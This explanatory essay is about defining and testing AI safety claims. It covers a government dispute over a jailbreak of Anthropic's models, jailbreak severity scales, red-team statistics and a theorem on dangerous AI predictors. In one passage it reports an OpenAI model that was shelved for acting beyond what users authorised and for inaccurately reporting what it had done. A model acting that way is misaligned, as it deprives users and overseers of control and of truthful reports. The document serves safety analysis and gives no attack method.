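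It is also unclear how strict the administration's standard was. Sacks described a demand to fix one bypass, which Anthropic largely did within weeks. Herrera and Nolan mention other press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build those. Only the second demand sets the acceptable level of risk at zero, since a company can fix one bypass and still leave some risk.

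Part of the quarrel was about facts and motives rather than how much risk is acceptable. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If officials had such evidence and did not share it, the two sides were estimating different risks. They also distrusted each other after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security.

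The government and Anthropic may have had an informal understanding about Fable 5. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release. Outsiders could have checked which of them was right if there had been a published threshold.

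### What changed before the government lifted the order

On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. This largely restored the situation of two weeks earlier, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had agreed to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and to quickly share information about serious jailbreaks.

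It had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. But the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and someone still has to decide whether the improvement is worth its drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of every million requests are harmful. A stricter filter catches 99 of them instead of 90, but it also blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 1%. It therefore blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests to stop 9 more harmful ones, or roughly 1,100 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the nine requests could do and how much worse the older model's answers are. The HSE asks the same kind of question about risks between its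 two limits.

Anthropic had faced this choice before the launch. As a safety margin, it set Fable's filters to block many requests that it thought were probably harmless, and it says Amazon's technique got past the filters only within that margin. This may well be true, but it left the company in the awkward position of arguing that a breach of its own filters did no harm. People outside the company could not easily tell how wide the margin was, so they had little basis for judging whether the breach was trivial.

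Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned "significant progress", but Wingrove and Metz report that it was unclear which steps had satisfied the government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. A filter that works in 99% of cases still leaves some risk, so the government must have accepted some risk.

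### Rating jailbreaks

Anthropic acknowledged after the dispute that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale of severity based on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works for
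- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Reviewers add up the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. They can raise the result if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. Capability gain and breadth mostly measure how bad an attack could be, and the other two mostly measure how likely it is, so the scale roughly resembles the usual formula for risk.

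A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0 without further scoring. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero, because other models could do the same things. The draft's criteria therefore favor Anthropic's position on the main issue in the June dispute. An official worried about the abilities that the safeguards restrict would want a fifth criterion, the strength of the underlying model.

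The scale rates a jailbreak relative to the tools available at the time, so the rating can fall while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it works less well as a limit on total risk, which needs a fixed baseline.

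The draft scale also does not specify a level at which a company should withdraw a model or a government may order it to, although Anthropic promises to start work on countermeasures immediately for the worst jailbreaks. Even if officials and Anthropic had agreed in June that the jailbreak was at level 1, they could still have disagreed about the recall. The companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it, so they have an interest in making it lenient, though Anthropic has asked governments and civil society for comments.

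### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Three months later, OpenAI held back a model without any government order. It had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them accurately what it had done. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) points out that both matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent takes actions that its user may not see.

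Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it had also become more persistent at completing tasks, which made it more useful, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI raised its alignment thresholds and introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of a model. The company could therefore compare GPT-6.1 Astra's results with a standard it had already set. In Fable's case, the government decided what was acceptable after the model had been released to the public and someone had found a fault.

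But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so it could lower the standard if a competitor pulled ahead. Jain's statement gave no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. If the standard was only to do no worse than the previous model, whatever risk GPT-6 Astra carried became acceptable by default. Aviation regulators also started from the existing record, but they turned it into a fixed public number that manufacturers cannot change on their own.

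On 30 November, OpenAI called for standards shared by all the leading developers in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

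## Writing a safety claim that can be tested

A developer that wants to show its safeguards are adequate, as OpenAI proposed in November, needs to state what they achieve in a form others can check. The most useful of the three readings of "safe model" provides an outline because it specifies a harm, a range of settings and a threshold. The company that signs such a claim and the auditor who tests it need a few more details.

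### The form of the claim

In symbols, the claim is:

for every c in C, P(m leads to H within T, given c) < p

The claim is that, for every setting c in the range C, the probability that system m leads to harm H within time T is below p. A setting is a whole deployment, including who has access, how many people try to misuse the system and which safeguards are running. A probability for a single conversation would leave out how much the system is used. If each conversation had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster and people held ten billion conversations a year, the developer should expect ten disasters a year.

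The writer has eight blanks to fill in:

- Model version and system: the exact versions of the model and of the rest of the system. A product name is not enough, because the company can change the model behind it.
- Range of settings: the users, uses and customers' instructions that the claim covers, how many attackers it allows for and how skilled they are. Any exclusions belong here too.
- Harm: an event that an outsider could recognise, including its size. DeepMind's reviewers had to supply their own definition of "severe harm".
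- Causal link: what counts as the system leading to the harm. If only extra harm counts, the writer has to say which other means of causing it were available, and on what date.
- Acceptance threshold: the number p, and whether it applies to each model, each developer or each year.
- Confidence: how sure the developer is that the risk really is below p.
- Period of validity: the date on which the claim lapses. This can come sooner than the end of T, so a developer might state a yearly risk and renew the claim every three months.
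- Changes that void the claim: events after which nobody should rely on it, such as a new tool, a weaker filter or the theft of the weights.

Companies often do not state the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's framework a score of 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability.

### An invented example

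Suppose, as an invented example, that a company announces that its new model is safe. When asked what that means, the company says the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. This is still too broad, because the model may already have explained fermentation to someone with bad intentions. The company therefore limits the claim to attacks that kill more than 50 people and that would have failed without the model, given the other means available on 1 January 2027. It also limits the claim to version 2.1 of its assistant, used with the filters, monitoring and account checks on its website.

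The company then estimates the risk. It expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to use the assistant for such an attack. Each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, and each one that does has a 0.1% chance of leading to an attack that would otherwise have failed:

1,000 × 1% × 0.1% = 0.01 expected attacks a year

This is one attack per century on average. For numbers this small, the expected number of attacks almost equals the probability of at least one, which is 0.995%.

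Now suppose someone posts a jailbreak online that works for everybody. The 1% becomes 100%:

1,000 × 100% × 0.1% = 1 expected attack a year

The risk is 100 times as high, even though there are no more attackers than before and they are no more skilled. If the safeguards failed independently, about 10 of the 1,000 attempts would get through in a typical year, and the number would almost never exceed 25 by chance. But a shared jailbreak would let all 1,000 through. The company's estimate therefore depends less on the 1% than on how likely a shared jailbreak is and how long it would last.

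Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one appears. If the company takes a month to fix it, about 83 attempts get through in that time, which adds roughly 0.05 × 83 × 0.1% = 0.004 expected attacks a year, for a total of about 0.014. If the jailbreak lasts all year, the total is about 0.06. The company decides that it can fix any shared jailbreak within a month, and writes:

> This claim covers version 2.1 of our assistant, used through our website with its filters, monitoring and account checks running. In any year with up to 1,000 serious attempts at misuse, the assistant has less than a 2% chance of leading to a biological attack that kills more than 50 people and would have failed without it, given the other means available on 1 January 2027. The claim applies to all users, including those who lie about their purpose, but not to anyone with a copy of the weights. We are 90% confident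 in it. It lapses on 31 March 2027, or earlier if we change the model, its tools or its safeguards, if someone steals the weights, or if a shared jailbreak goes unfixed for more than a month.

A reader can now disagree with a specific part of the claim, such as the limit of 2% a year. That limit is 100 times the annual risk that Britain's HSE considers intolerable for an accident killing 50 people at one industrial site. A regulator could reject the claim for that reason alone, even if it believed all the company's estimates.

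The 90% confidence is a problem too. If the company is wrong, the risk might be far above 2%. Suppose it could be as high as 50% in that case. The overall probability of an attack could then reach:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

Most of this comes from the company's doubts about its own estimate. The last condition also needs a promise that the company won't let the claim lapse while leaving the assistant running with an unfixed jailbreak. Otherwise, the public would lose the assurance just when the danger was greatest.

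### Published models of the same kind

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a more detailed version for a hypothetical developer. It calculates the added risk by multiplying the yearly number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage from each success, then subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant. An attempt counts only if a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks on it. Instead of using a single pass rate, the developer records how long testers take to get answers to a set of harmful requests, adding time whenever the system would have banned their accounts. The developer then compares the result with how long an attacker would be willing to keep trying.

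The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release, and has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers need time to carry out their plans. They caution that the method doesn't suit harms that an attacker could cause within days or with only a few requests.

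They also admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, though they think a developer can err on the side of caution with each. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack, which looks optimistic because news of a working jailbreak could easily attract more attackers.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes a similar calculation for hacking. It combines the number of attackers, their chance of success at each stage and the damage into an expected annual loss. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) does the same kind of calculation for biological weapons. It multiplies the chances of success at each step of a model's instructions, weights the result by expected casualties, and uses the number of mass murders in 2017 (30) as a yearly rate. With 30 attempts a year instead of 1,000,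 the invented company's first estimate would fall from 0.01 to 0.0003. No test of the assistant could show which figure is more accurate, so the company was wise to make the number of attempts a condition of its claim.

### What testing alone can support

Tests can support the 1% pass rate. Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail. If the true pass rate is f, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

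(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. About 300 clean trials would therefore support a claim that the pass rate is at most 1%. After 10,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be 0.03%. Supporting a bound of one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to published sets of test prompts. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited set, cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result on that test 59% of the time. Kaur also defends such tests against people who call them worthless, because a few hundred prompts are enough to detect a failure that happens 1% of the time, though far too few to detect rare catastrophes.

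The trials also have to be independent, and test prompts often come in families written from one template. If each family has k prompts and the correlation between results within a family is ρ, the n prompts provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%. Similarly, an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has carried out one trial. Developers don't always publish enough data to make these corrections. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 harmful prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal,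 so outsiders cannot work out the rate per response.

Skilled attacks can provide more evidence per trial. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new system, the odds that the system is acceptable become nine times as high. In one of Kaur's comparisons, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But testers have to measure those two percentages by trying the campaign on systems already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and few developers report having done this.

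A bound from testing applies only to settings that resemble the test, because the calculation treats the trials as random draws from those settings. If testers write only in English and the safeguards fail in Welsh, even a million clean trials will miss the problem. Kaur found that prompts in two popular test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. The invented claim depends on real attacks, which the sets might still resemble, but no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also notes that the test cases engineers already have often don't follow the distribution of real conditions.

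Even a perfectly representative test measures only the average failure rate across the settings in C, while the claim covers every setting. An average of 0.03% could mean a 3% failure rate in one setting out of every 100 and no failures in the rest. A developer therefore has to separately test the settings it is most worried about, with a large number of trials in each.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct for a mismatch between testing and use if its size is known. For example, if a kind of task is ten times as common in use as in the test, each new failure on it counts ten times. Nobody knows that ratio for attacks when the attackers haven't yet decided what to try.

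Their method estimates the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. In a collection of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, they identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average before they could be 95% confident that the chance of a new kind in the next session was below 10%. This bound is much weaker than the 3/n bound for the same number of clean trials, because new kinds of failure kept turning up. Developers can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough without invalidating the statistics.

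These methods can do little to rule out a shared jailbreak. Ten thousand failed attempts by people who don't know the trick are weak evidence that nobody else will find it. A long search by skilled people who are free to invent new attacks is better evidence, but it doesn't yield a simple bound like 3/n.

### A taxonomy of safety claims

Lee and colleagues try to make safety claims more precise by classifying them and providing templates. Some claims assert safety directly, either in absolute terms or in comparison with another system. Others hold only within stated limits, such as text from approved sources. A third group relies on something the system cannot do because of the controls around it or the model itself. The groups can overlap, and one safety case may use several.

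The 112 reviewed studies often had incomplete acceptance criteria. Many authors argued that a system was no worse than an existing one without establishing how safe the existing one was, or how large a difference would matter. At most 10% of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release. The templates therefore require writers to state any comparison or threshold they use, the standards their evidence must meet, and the changes that call for a new assessment.

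The templates don't guarantee a precise claim, however. In one example, the claim is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. This specifies the range of settings but not the harm or the threshold. Another template, for threshold-based claims, requires explicit numerical limits and would supply the missing threshold.

Lee and colleagues also tried their approach on a government system for assessing bids for contracts, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 made-up bids, the rate of inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% for a human and the AI and 3.0% for two humans, both below the preset limit of 5%. They concluded that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. But the difference of 0.2 percentage points is equivalent to less than half a bid in 200, so the test shows only that the two arrangements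 were similar. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of fairness, because two reviewers who share a prejudice will agree. One advantage of the approach is that it made these weaknesses easy to find.

### A theorem about dangerous predictors

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim for a mathematical guarantee about a proposed design called Scientist AI. The central part of the design is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and is meant to have no goals of its own. The designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that would, by the predictor's estimate, raise the probability of H too much.

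The theorem defines "dangerous" relative to H and a threshold, A_safe. It measures risk in log-odds, which for a probability q are ln(q / (1 − q)). A predictor is dangerous if:

log-odds of H with the guarded predictor in use − log-odds of H if it never answers > A_safe

For a rare event, a threshold of 0.7 would let the predictor roughly double the probability of H, for example from one in a million to two in a million, or from 1% to 2%. The invented company's limit of 2% is absolute, so it doesn't grow with the background risk.

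The theorem then limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

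The proof takes only a few lines, so the guarantee is only as good as its assumptions:

- Training must not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors. To make this plausible, the design forbids any training signal that rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.
- Dangerous predictors must be rare at every level of loss. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated errors.
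- Even an ideal, honest predictor must stay below A_safe over the whole deployment, although many answers that are acceptable one at a time could add up to a large risk.
- Nobody may have shaped the training data or the predictor's starting assumptions to steer it towards harm.

Nobody can directly calculate C_bad or R_shell. Testers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. To illustrate why R_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgments, and suppose that 1% of predictors make each one. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, which matters because a single blind spot could cause thousands of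 those errors at once.

The theorem would not help the invented company, because it does not cover deliberate misuse by people. It also does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, or models trained by rewarding them for the results of their actions. Within its scope, it does show that "dangerous" can have an exact mathematical definition. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H and A_safe to people, and call the choice of H a "very difficult normative question".

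### The critics' objection to the finished claim

The invented company's claim describes a system under stated conditions, since it mentions filters, account checks, the number of attackers and the other means available to them. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that it is therefore no longer about a model. But changing the model alone could still change whether the claim is true.

The claim does answer their argument about missing information because, like any uplift claim, it allows for users who lie and doesn't require the assistant to distinguish a student from an attacker.

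A claim written this way only partly answers the objection that a developer will choose convenient settings. Readers can at least see that the claim excludes stolen weights, and a regulator could insist on a separate claim about theft. But the company can list only the changes it has thought of. If customers find a new way to use the assistant that makes attacks easier, the claim may become false even though none of the listed changes has occurred.

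The claim also doesn't cover usefulness, so the company would have to separately report the share of legitimate biology questions that the assistant refuses.

### The difference between well defined and provable

A claim is well defined if the facts make it true or false. It is provable with present methods if someone can collect enough evidence to settle it. For example, "There is an even number of fish in this lake" is well defined but would be very hard to prove.

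The invented claim is well defined, apart from some vagueness about what counts as a "serious" attempt, but present methods can prove only parts of it. The company can measure the pass rate against known kinds of attack and run drills to time how quickly it fixes a jailbreak. It cannot stage biological attacks, so the 0.1% has to come from harmless laboratory trials and expert judgment. The 5% chance of a shared jailbreak is largely a guess. Experience after release wouldn't settle the question either, because the company will replace the assistant long before enough time has passed. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 150 years without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 2%.

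Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the problem is more fundamental. Engineers can trust a device after a limited number of tests because the tests confirm a theory of how it works. Worden imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. However many of its answers are right, the next could be wrong, whereas a few tests of an ordinary calculator support a general theory of how it multiplies. On this view, a large neural network resembles the table, because a full theory of it would be a list of billions of connection strengths.

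Random sampling can estimate a device's error rate without any theory of the device. If someone drew 10,000 multiplications at random from those that users actually request, and the table got them all right, its error rate for those users would very probably be below 0.03%. Worden therefore goes too far in concluding that a network which passes a test has passed only that test. But Worden is right about requests unlike those in the sample, which attackers deliberately look for.

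Worden proposes enclosing the network in a system that engineers understand, so that they can show the system will do no harm whatever the network does. This can work when the system carries out the dangerous action itself. If software outside the model blocks every order for laboratory supplies, engineers can check that software without understanding the model. It is much harder when the system only gives advice, because the guardrail would have to predict what a person will do with the answer. Worden therefore thinks the guardrail would need a model of human society as well as of the physical world. In the invented example, the attack takes place in somebody's laboratory, weeks after the conversation ends.
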